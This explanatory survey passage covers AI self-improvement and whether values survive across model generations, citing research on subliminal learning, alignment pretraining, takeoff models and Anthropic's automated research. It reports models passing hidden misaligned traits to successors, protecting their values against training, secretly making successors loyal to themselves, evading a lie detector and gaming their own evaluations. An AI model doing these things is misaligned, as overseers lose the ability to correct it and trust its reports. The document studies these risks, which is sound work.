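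A simple test can miss a model's trait. Feng and colleagues asked student models to name their favourite animal in one word. Many answered "Qwen", but still included the teacher model's favourite animal in their stories.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that researchers have transferred misalignment, as well as preferences for animals, from teacher models to student models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden preferences also pass between models that process images as well as text, and that more training data strengthens the transfer.

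Cloud and co-authors held that the teacher and student must share a base model, the version before developers adapt it for particular uses, for transfer to occur. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but only weak transfer. One proposed explanation is that, inside a given model, the idea of a cat is linked to certain numbers, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A student with the same links can reproduce the teacher's numbers most easily by coming to favour cats. The same numbers might push a model with different links toward something else, or have no particular effect on its preferences.

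Some related methods depend less on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a favourite subject answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove every answer that refers to that subject. The preference can still pass to a student with a different base model, apparently because faint hints of it remain in the text. People who read the data can often spot these hints.

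A model can influence a successor without writing any of its training data. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with existing pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. They keep the pairs where an instruction such as "you love owls" most increases how strongly a teacher model favors the preferred answer. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the bias described in the instruction. Models already help filter training data and judge answers, so a predecessor could influence its successor through the data it selects as well as the data it writes.

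Subliminal learning could both help and harm value preservation. Yudkowsky's 245 components of human value are hard to write down, but a model that had learned them might pass some of them on to its successor without anyone having to list them. It could pass on a hidden flaw in the same way, and a person who read every line of the training data might find nothing wrong.

Subliminal inheritance depends on a shared base model, so developers who suspected a flaw could weaken its transfer by starting the next generation from a different base. This would also weaken the transfer of good traits. If later machines in an intelligence explosion had entirely new designs, they would probably share no base with their predecessors. Subliminal inheritance would then be weakest between the generations that differed most, and the designers would have to pass on values by other means.

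The experiments do not show that a complete set of values can pass from one model to another. Each teacher had a single preference, and only because the researchers had just told it to have that preference. The student picked up something closer to a role than a lasting value. A successor might likewise learn from a role its predecessor was playing, for example if developers had asked the older model to write dialogue for a villain.

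### Whether early dispositions survive later training

Even if a successor starts with good values, its developers will keep training it. A language model usually learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge collection of text, and in post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether dispositions from pretraining survive post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

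The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, which differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. Two received extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their text. Each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned option in 4,174 short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option after pretraining.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Other scenarios |
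|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also affected choices in situations they did not cover, which suggests that the model had learned more than a list of answers. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas a model that had read almost nothing about AI might not recognise the danger.

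All four models then went through the same post-training. In a test that instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one given good examples.

Bad dispositions did not persist in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training remove it. But when they added such documents only late in pretraining, the harm lasted. Good examples also worked well when added late. After post-training, a model trained on them only in a short final stage chose the misaligned option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for one trained on them throughout. Whether a disposition lasts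 therefore depends on both the content and the timing of the examples.

The post-training was also a fairly weak test of whether good dispositions would last. Its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. The dispositions may have lasted partly because the post-training did not work against them. Tice and colleagues did not use the long reinforcement learning that is now common at leading laboratories, and they had the resources to train each model only once. In a separate test, good examples in pretraining did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

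One scenario tests value preservation directly: a model designing its successor can either align it with the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The test counts the second option as misaligned. A model with a perfect score would let its developers change the next generation's values, which is the opposite of what Omohundro expected of an agent that protects its goals. If this willingness lasted, the successor would inherit a form of corrigibility, though choosing an option in a short scenario is much easier than giving up one's values in practice.

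In other experiments, some models have acted to protect their existing values during training. Tice and colleagues hope that a model that starts post-training with values close to the intended ones would be less likely to pick up a bad goal and then protect it, but they have not tested this.

### What remains untested

Pu and colleagues list the lengths of some leading studies of self-improving systems: 15 self-edits in one, two training cycles in another, 20 or 40 rounds of experience in a third, and 100 search steps in a fourth. These numbers are not comparable, because the units counted range from a revised instruction to a retrained model. The experiments on subliminal learning cover only one step from teacher to student.

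Short experiments cannot show how values would drift over many generations. A loss of 1 per cent in every generation and a loss that starts at 1 per cent and halves each time would differ by little more than one percentage point after three generations, but would produce very different models by the hundredth. One of the longer experiments that Pu and colleagues describe followed image classifiers for ten generations, and the differences in accuracy between racial and age groups grew. This is a reason for caution about repeated training on generated data, but the experiment measured the classifiers' accuracy rather than their values.

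The successors in these experiments were also only slightly more capable than their predecessors. SAHOO improved code quality by 18 per cent, and the other agents got better at familiar kinds of task. Unlike Tegmark's soul-saving machine, none of them came to understand the world so much better that its old goals stopped making sense. A model that keeps its values through improvements this small might still lose them in a larger one.

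Behaviour alone also cannot show what a model values. If an agent stops refusing to write malicious software, it may no longer value avoiding harm, may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have become used to answering every programming question. Researchers could separate these explanations better by testing the same value in several unfamiliar situations and by checking whether a reminder restores the old behaviour, which it did only partly in the memory experiment.

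Tests become less reliable if systems learn to pass them. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, training a model against a lie detector sometimes taught it to evade the detector. In another, a system improved its skills and its evaluation methods together. Without fixed reference points, one of its tests for written reports passed almost all of them.

Evidence is especially scarce for systems that improve the method they use to improve themselves. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to show this. Only four compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point with equal resources.

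Pu and colleagues propose running two copies of a system from the same starting state for several generations with the same resources, one using the old improvement method and the other using the new one. Independent testers would check every required property at each scheduled stage. A run would fail if it violated a requirement at any stage, even if the first and last versions both passed.

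## The time between generations: Toby Ord's model of takeoff

Pu and colleagues propose checks at every stage, but a fast takeoff might not leave enough time for them. Suppose testers need 30 days to find out whether a generation has kept its predecessor's values. If each generation takes a year, they finish long before the next one exists. If each takes a day, another 30 exist by the time they finish. If each of those 30 loses 1 per cent of the values it inherits, about 74 per cent would remain (0.99³⁰).

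Ord gives further reasons to worry about speed. Recursive self-improvement would probably accelerate AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would leave no time to learn from the harm done by intermediate models. A lead of a few months over a rival would also become a much larger gap in ability, so the leader's values would be more likely to decide the outcome.

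### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion use an equation that economists also use for growth:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much present capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, doubling A doubles dA/dt, and if r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles it. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

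| r | Type of growth | A after 0.9 years | A after 0.99 years | A after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0 | Straight line | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ½ | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 | No finite value |

For any r above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite level before a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Researchers who use such models expect actual growth to depart from the equation before that date, though perhaps only after capability has grown by many orders of magnitude.

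New ideas tend to get harder to find, which might seem to keep r below 1. In one standard economic model, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on what they already know:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if they find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research instead, and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips, then a fixed stock of chips, C, does the work of C × A researchers. Substituting this for L makes the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 0.5 for human researchers and 1.2 for AI. The equation can therefore have an asymptote even though each idea is harder to find than the last. Ord cautions that this describes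 growth in the quantity of AI labour rather than in AI's intelligence.

### Counting generations

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a better AI has to be finished before it can help build its successor. Ord therefore counts generations and asks how long each one takes, which he calls the generation time.

If generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no asymptote, because only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount of capability. Suppose capability starts at 10, and each generation takes six months and squares it. After five generations, or two and a half years, capability is 10³², which is enormous but still finite.

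Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up without limit. Generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the first 12,000 or so generations fit into ten years, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about a century, and there is an asymptote even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

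The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Ord retells his example, in which AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

### Adding a month to check values

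In a faster version, the first generation takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. Suppose developers spend one month checking each generation's values before they start on the next.

| Generations completed | Months without checks | Months with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 112.0 |

Without checks, there is an asymptote at 12 months. If developers run the checks, they complete only two generations in that time, and the asymptote disappears because no generation can take less than a month. If each generation doubled capability, growth would still settle at about 4,000-fold a year.

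The calculation does not show that a month of checking would detect drift. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied passed a test shortly before its safety collapsed. If testers spent the month on the wrong questions, they would only delay the problem. Testing would probably also get harder, since more capable systems would be better at recognising tests and would do more things that people didn't understand.

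The delay also disappears if developers don't wait for the results. A company could start on the fourth generation while testers were still examining the third, and the testers would fall further behind each time. Or it could have AI do the checking. If the first check took a month and each later one half as long as the one before, the checks would add only two months in total, and the asymptote would return at month 14. People would then depend on the values of the AI that did the checking.

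Physical limits may impose a minimum generation time even if nobody checks anything. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if the model stays the same. These improvements still matter for safety, because changes to memory and workflow alone made Shao and colleagues' agents less safe. Testers who examined only new models would miss such changes.

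Ord thinks an explosion might therefore have several phases. Growth would accelerate while generation time fell, continue at a fast exponential rate once generation time reached its minimum, and eventually level off. It might level off because of limits in the chips, the training data or the AI that started the process, so different explosions could end at different levels. The pause near human level that Salib predicts would amount to one very long generation.

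### One agent or a whole economy

In Ord's model, A could describe a single AI or a whole research system. The difference matters a great deal for values, because testers can examine one agent's values more easily than an economy's. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), largely a collection of blog posts from 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about which is more likely.

Yudkowsky expects one AI to reach a point where it can improve itself strongly and repeatedly, and to pull far ahead of everyone else. He thinks that, by default, its builders would not understand it well. It would change itself haphazardly at first, and its values might drift. Once it became intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes would preserve its values, it would fix them permanently, whatever they had become by then. He wants builders to guarantee from the start that its values would last through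 a billion changes. On this view, drift is most dangerous early on, and people would have to check the AI's values before it fixed them.

Hanson expects improvement to come from many firms and AIs that trade with each other. He points to the inventor Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968, the team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But it never came close to dominating anything, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would be different because it could enlarge and redesign its own mind, while Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains.

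Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would form different concepts even of an apple, so neither could easily use the other's knowledge. Hanson replied that commercial software tends to converge on shared standards, and that a successful AI would have to inherit a lot of human knowledge.

Language models support Hanson on this point. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a model can learn from text written by another model with a different base. He was less right about the form the knowledge would take, since he had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Shared knowledge also doesn't rule out a runaway leader, because a company could learn from everyone else's published work while keeping its best model private.

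In Hanson's view, no single agent's values decide the outcome. People inherit values along with tools and habits, competition shapes all three, and he expects values to keep changing as they always have. When Yudkowsky asked for an example of a change that might occur, Hanson suggested that digital copies of people might be only mildly upset at the prospect of death, because many other recent copies of them would live on. That didn't strike him as terrible. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody valued what people value now.

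In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace made a similar objection. She thought it would be bad if value systems that produced nothing she considered good came to dominate the long-term future. Hanson again pointed to how much human values have already changed.

That history is only partly reassuring. People changed their values slowly, and each generation raised the next and had to live alongside it. Hanson himself guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to every month. If today's economy doubles about every 20 years, five doublings take a century, but at one doubling a month they could take five months. Values might drift through the same mixture of inheritance and competition as before, but most people alive at the start would see the result.

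Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether those people would be safe. Hanson thinks AIs would keep at least limited property rights to maintain peace among themselves, and that even a tiny share of such a rich economy would then be plenty for humans. Yudkowsky expects that AIs able to inspect each other's code would easily agree to exclude humans from their legal system, so he fears a spread-out explosion too.

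Preventing drift across an economy would require far more control than preventing it in one machine. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, observed that either every team must agree to use good values, or the first successful team must use them and then stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require. He compared it to raising children so committed to certain teachings that they could no longer question them. His worry applies equally to Bostrom's singleton, which would protect conscious life by controlling everyone else.

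### Improvement without an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) goes further than Hanson and removes the self-improving agent altogether. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing chips, searching for better network designs and writing benchmarks, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. Separate systems could take over these tasks one by one and might eventually do them all. AI could then improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

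A translation service illustrates the idea. It might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but its task ends once it has translated the text. A separate development service would build the next version with data from millions of uses. The old translator would have no part in designing its replacement and no reason to care about its goals.

In such a system, no single agent's values carry forward from one generation to the next. Omohundro's argument would mostly not apply, because a service with a limited task has no long-term goal to protect. Task descriptions, tests and data carry forward instead, including models that predict what people would approve of. These are more like fixed objectives than an agent's values, and they can have the same faults as fixed objectives. The tampered benchmark in the Hyperagents experiment led to insecure code in later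 versions, although nobody had given the system a malicious aim.

Drexler also thinks that people could supervise this process without slowing it down much. Basic research, such as the search for better training methods, could run quickly with little human guidance, while people concentrated on applications, where their guidance helps make products useful. This would work if basic research produced only harmless components. But experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a new training method can change the preferences a model learns, so some of the changes that most need checking might happen in basic research, where people would be watching least.

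Safe services would not stop people from building agents, either. Drexler argues that self-transforming agents would offer little extra value, but he accepts that some people will want systems that plan and act in the world. Developers have since built many agents based on language models, including the self-modifying ones in the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system still partly fits his picture, because a fixed outer process chose which agents to keep. Drexler also accepts that competition could produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents.

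### Reasons to expect no explosion

Hanson considered the fastest version of Yudkowsky's scenario far outside what most specialists would predict. He estimated that for an AI to go from unimportant to dominant in a week, its capability would have to double about sixty times, or roughly once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of development first, and that his argument would still matter if the fast part took two years. Hanson also argued that the visible flaws in human thinking do not make minds easy to improve, just as someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

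In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) expresses the case for diminishing returns as an equation. He starts from Bostrom's proposal that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if resistance rises in the same way, the two increases cancel out and growth becomes close to linear.

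He then argues that a lone agent would meet strong resistance to improving at least one important skill, prediction. It could make its calculations more accurate only until they were exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. To improve its starting assumptions, it would need new evidence, which it could get only by interacting with the world.

Benthall doesn't claim that this argument is decisive. An agent that begins a million times below a limit can still improve a great deal before reaching it. The argument is also much stronger against one isolated program than against a company or an economy, which can buy chips and collect data, so it counts more against Yudkowsky's scenario than against Hanson's or Drexler's.

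El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies on the historical record instead. He writes that every experiment on self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He also reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

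The first claim was too strong even when he made it, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already made large gains over 80 rounds, though only in the software around its language model. The test scores are also weak evidence because they can't exceed 100 per cent. An improvement from 90 to 95 per cent looks small but halves the number of errors.

Evidence from 2026 further weakens El Louadi's case. Ord reports that AI now helps to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, though he still calls these minor examples of partial automation. In Conitzer's test, an AI trained a small language model and then worked on improving it, which is part of what El Louadi considered missing. Neither example shows that an explosion has begun, because neither is a long series of generations in which each is better than the last at building its successor. The laboratories' own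 measurements of how much research is done by AI are more direct evidence.

Ord also notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has grown exponentially or perhaps faster in recent years. But this measure could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at one range of computer tasks, even if it lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

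The smoothness of past progress doesn't settle the question either. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After one year, A is 2.7 if r is 1 and 2.9 if r is 1.1, a difference that rough measurements of intelligence could easily miss. After nine years, the values are about 8,000 and 10 billion. Rising growth rates don't prove that there is an asymptote, because growth can accelerate for ever without one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the form of the equation. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

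Even if the sceptics are right about all of this, testers could still run out of time. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at today's pace, and ten months' worth would happen during a check that takes one month.

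## AI laboratories whose models help build the next model

By late 2026, AI companies were using their models to help develop the next ones. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which has published figures on its own research and let outsiders examine some of its internal data.

### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast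 in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures.

A large gain on one task can mean a much smaller gain overall. Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project, and AI makes the coding 52 times as fast. The researchers still need as long as before to choose experiments and wait for results, so they finish the project slightly less than twice as fast.

Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, and put the share at 26 per cent for August 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to hand over, which is doubtful if the company handed over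 the easiest tasks first.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training, and they interviewed key staff. In the conclusions that thezvi quotes, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

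METR's main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would inflate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also has doubts because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

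METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI mostly assists people rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. As with the coding example, people could be right about their own tasks even though the company as a whole had sped up much less.

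In an intelligence explosion, each new model would raise the pace of progress further. Doubling the pace once is not enough, because it could mean only that k has doubled in Ord's growth equation, after which progress would follow the same kind of curve at a higher speed. METR thinks there is a significant risk of an explosion, because it found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it isn't confident about that.

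Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too.

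### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a single model would meet this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of that gain and the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration.

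In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two, but it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of numbers in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

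On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgements could be right, since the announcement was about the direction of the company's research rather than any single model.

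A company has good reason to decide early, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened. But it hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge whether it was right this time.

### How the next model gets its values

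All of these measurements are about speed and ability. If a company doubled its pace, METR's index would look the same whether each model kept its predecessor's values exactly or the values drifted further with each model.

AI companies mostly try to give their models good values by means of a written text. Anthropic calls its text a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Developers use the text to train each new model and to test whether the training worked. In one method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI, a model does much of the work:

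1. The model answers many requests, including some that invite harmful answers.
2. It criticises its answers by the principles in the text and rewrites them. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better.
4. Developers use these choices to decide which answers to reward in further training.

Omohundro expected an agent to pass on its values because it would want them to survive. An AI company can pass on a model's values even if the model doesn't want this. It could delete the model, train a new one from scratch to follow the same written description of values, and get similar values if the training worked. It could also revise the description first, which is much easier than persuading an agent to give up a goal it is protecting.

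A constitution's wording can stay the same while models' interpretation of it changes. Suppose the constitution requires honesty, and a user asks for help with the wording of a business plan that will obviously lose money. Someone has to decide whether a model that fixes the grammar without mentioning the losses has been honest. If the old model marks the new one's answers, its judgment becomes part of the training. A slightly lenient model would train a slightly lenient successor, which might mark the next model's answers more leniently still. After ten generations, a model could often withhold unwelcome facts and still count as honest. If people marked a sample of every generation's answers by the original standard, they would have a chance to correct each model before it trained the next.

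The old model can also influence its successor by writing the training code or choosing the data. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that data can carry preferences that nobody can see in it. Anthropic's constitution therefore tells Claude not to influence the training or values of AI models in ways that the people responsible for it have not approved. Tice and colleagues tested models' willingness to do this in their scenario about a model designing its successor.

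The rule can't prevent accidents. For example, a model might write a filter to remove badly written examples from the training data, and the filter might also remove most of the examples in which an assistant admits that it doesn't know something. The next model might then become more confident and less honest, although the developers didn't want that and the old model didn't write the filter for that purpose. As models write more code, there are more opportunities for mistakes like this, and fewer people have read all of the code.

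### Checking a model before it helps with the next one

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the new ones, and tests of their alignment. It also lists several weaknesses in the argument. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

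Experience with earlier models is good evidence about a new one if the new one closely resembles them. A mechanic who has serviced five versions of an engine can reasonably expect to understand the sixth. But that experience would count for less if the earlier versions had designed the later ones, using a method that also kept changing. In an intelligence explosion, this part of Anthropic's argument would become weaker while more depended on it.

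Laboratories may also have little time to gain experience with each model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Two of them therefore seem to have arrived at about the same time as METR's 11-week study.

Anthropic's policy for this situation includes a plan to have "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, in which researchers would examine a model's internal workings and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Zinner reports that the company nevertheless warned investors that it might lose sight of some processes, making them hard for people to understand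 and control.

These measures would make deliberate sabotage harder and leave a record of accidents such as the faulty filter. They would be less useful against a change that the monitoring AI didn't recognise as a problem. If the monitor came from the same line of models as the AI it watched, the two might share a mistaken idea of honesty, which the monitor wouldn't flag.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

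If AI speeds up work on making models more capable but people still do all the alignment research, that research will fall behind. Many people who work on AI safety therefore want to automate alignment research too. Anthropic has begun to try this, and in August 2026 it tested automated alignment researchers on ten target failures. Such tests can show whether AI helps with problems people have already identified, but they are a poor guide to how well it would notice new ones.

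Conitzer sees reason to worry about new kinds of failure because, in the last two years, leading models have failed in several ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. One example is a recent finding that reasoning models can reason their way out of their safety training, even when the training in reasoning that made this possible was harmless. He thinks people need to stay involved because they keep learning from such surprises.

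He welcomes AI's help with alignment research but considers fully automating it almost a contradiction. The AI that took over the research would itself have to be aligned, and creating it would be the last alignment work people did. They would have to get it right without knowing what kind of machines would follow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in the title of their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

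Someone who favours automation could reply that the first system doesn't need to be perfect, because errors could shrink with every generation if each system builds a successor slightly better aligned than itself. This requires each system to judge correctly what "better aligned" means. If a system gets that wrong, its successors will move steadily toward the wrong target and may still report excellent progress.

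Having a person approve each step may not help much if that person can't follow the work. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom software has labelled high-risk. Experienced judges tend to go along with such labels, even though they know this kind of case well. People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI about the safety of an even more capable one.

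His objection has less force while automation is partial. As long as researchers can understand the results, test them and go back to an earlier model, they can still align a later system. So the important question is when people can no longer correct the AI's work. They could lose that ability without deciding to hand over control, if they kept approving proposals they understood a little less each time.

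### When it makes sense to start

A company that thinks recursive self-improvement is dangerous may still start it because a rival will. In Conitzer's two-player game, a player who starts the process gains a payoff of 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. A player's best choice depends on r and on whether the damage from two processes adds up.

If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so it is worth starting whenever r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is negative whenever r is above ½. When r is between ½ and 1, both players therefore start and end up worse off than if neither had.

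If a second process does no further harm, a player whose rival has already started gains a full 1 by starting too.

| Expected damage, r | The damage adds up | The damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start, and each gets 0.5. | Both start, and each gets 0.75. |
| ¾ | Both start, and each gets −0.5. Both would have preferred that neither did. | Both start, and each gets 0.25. |
| 3/2 | Neither starts, and each gets 0. Starting is a mistake whatever the other does. | Either neither starts and each gets 0, or both start and each gets −0.5. |

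When r is ¾, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the damage adds up. If it doesn't, both players prefer both starting to neither starting. When r is 3/2, the game is safer if the damage adds up, because each player then has a selfish reason to hold back even if the other doesn't. If the damage doesn't add up, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to copy the other.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies in between. Suppose a second process does half as much damage as the first. If r is ¾, both players would still start and each would get −0.125, so the dilemma returns in a milder form. If r is 3/2, each player should still do whatever the other does.

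To illustrate the case where r is 3/2 and the damage isn't additive, Conitzer describes two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one is already burning candles, though, the other gains nothing by going without. They might get into this absurd situation by habit, if they had always burned tiny candles safely and the shops then began selling only large ones. AI companies may similarly be used to pushing ahead because earlier models were much less dangerous. Since both tenants would be better off without candles, he thinks they should be able to agree to stop, and that AI companies should be able to as well.

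For simplicity, the game assumes that both players face the same r and know its value. In reality, nobody knows r, and companies may disagree about it. A company that considers itself unusually careful may also think its own process would do less damage than a rival's, which would give it a reason to get there first that the game leaves out. Its rivals might well think the same about themselves.

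### Calls to slow down

A white paper by 22 researchers and executives warned of an intelligence explosion in September 2026. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of the group's scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. The group also estimated that once AI could do research at an expert level, one developer might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

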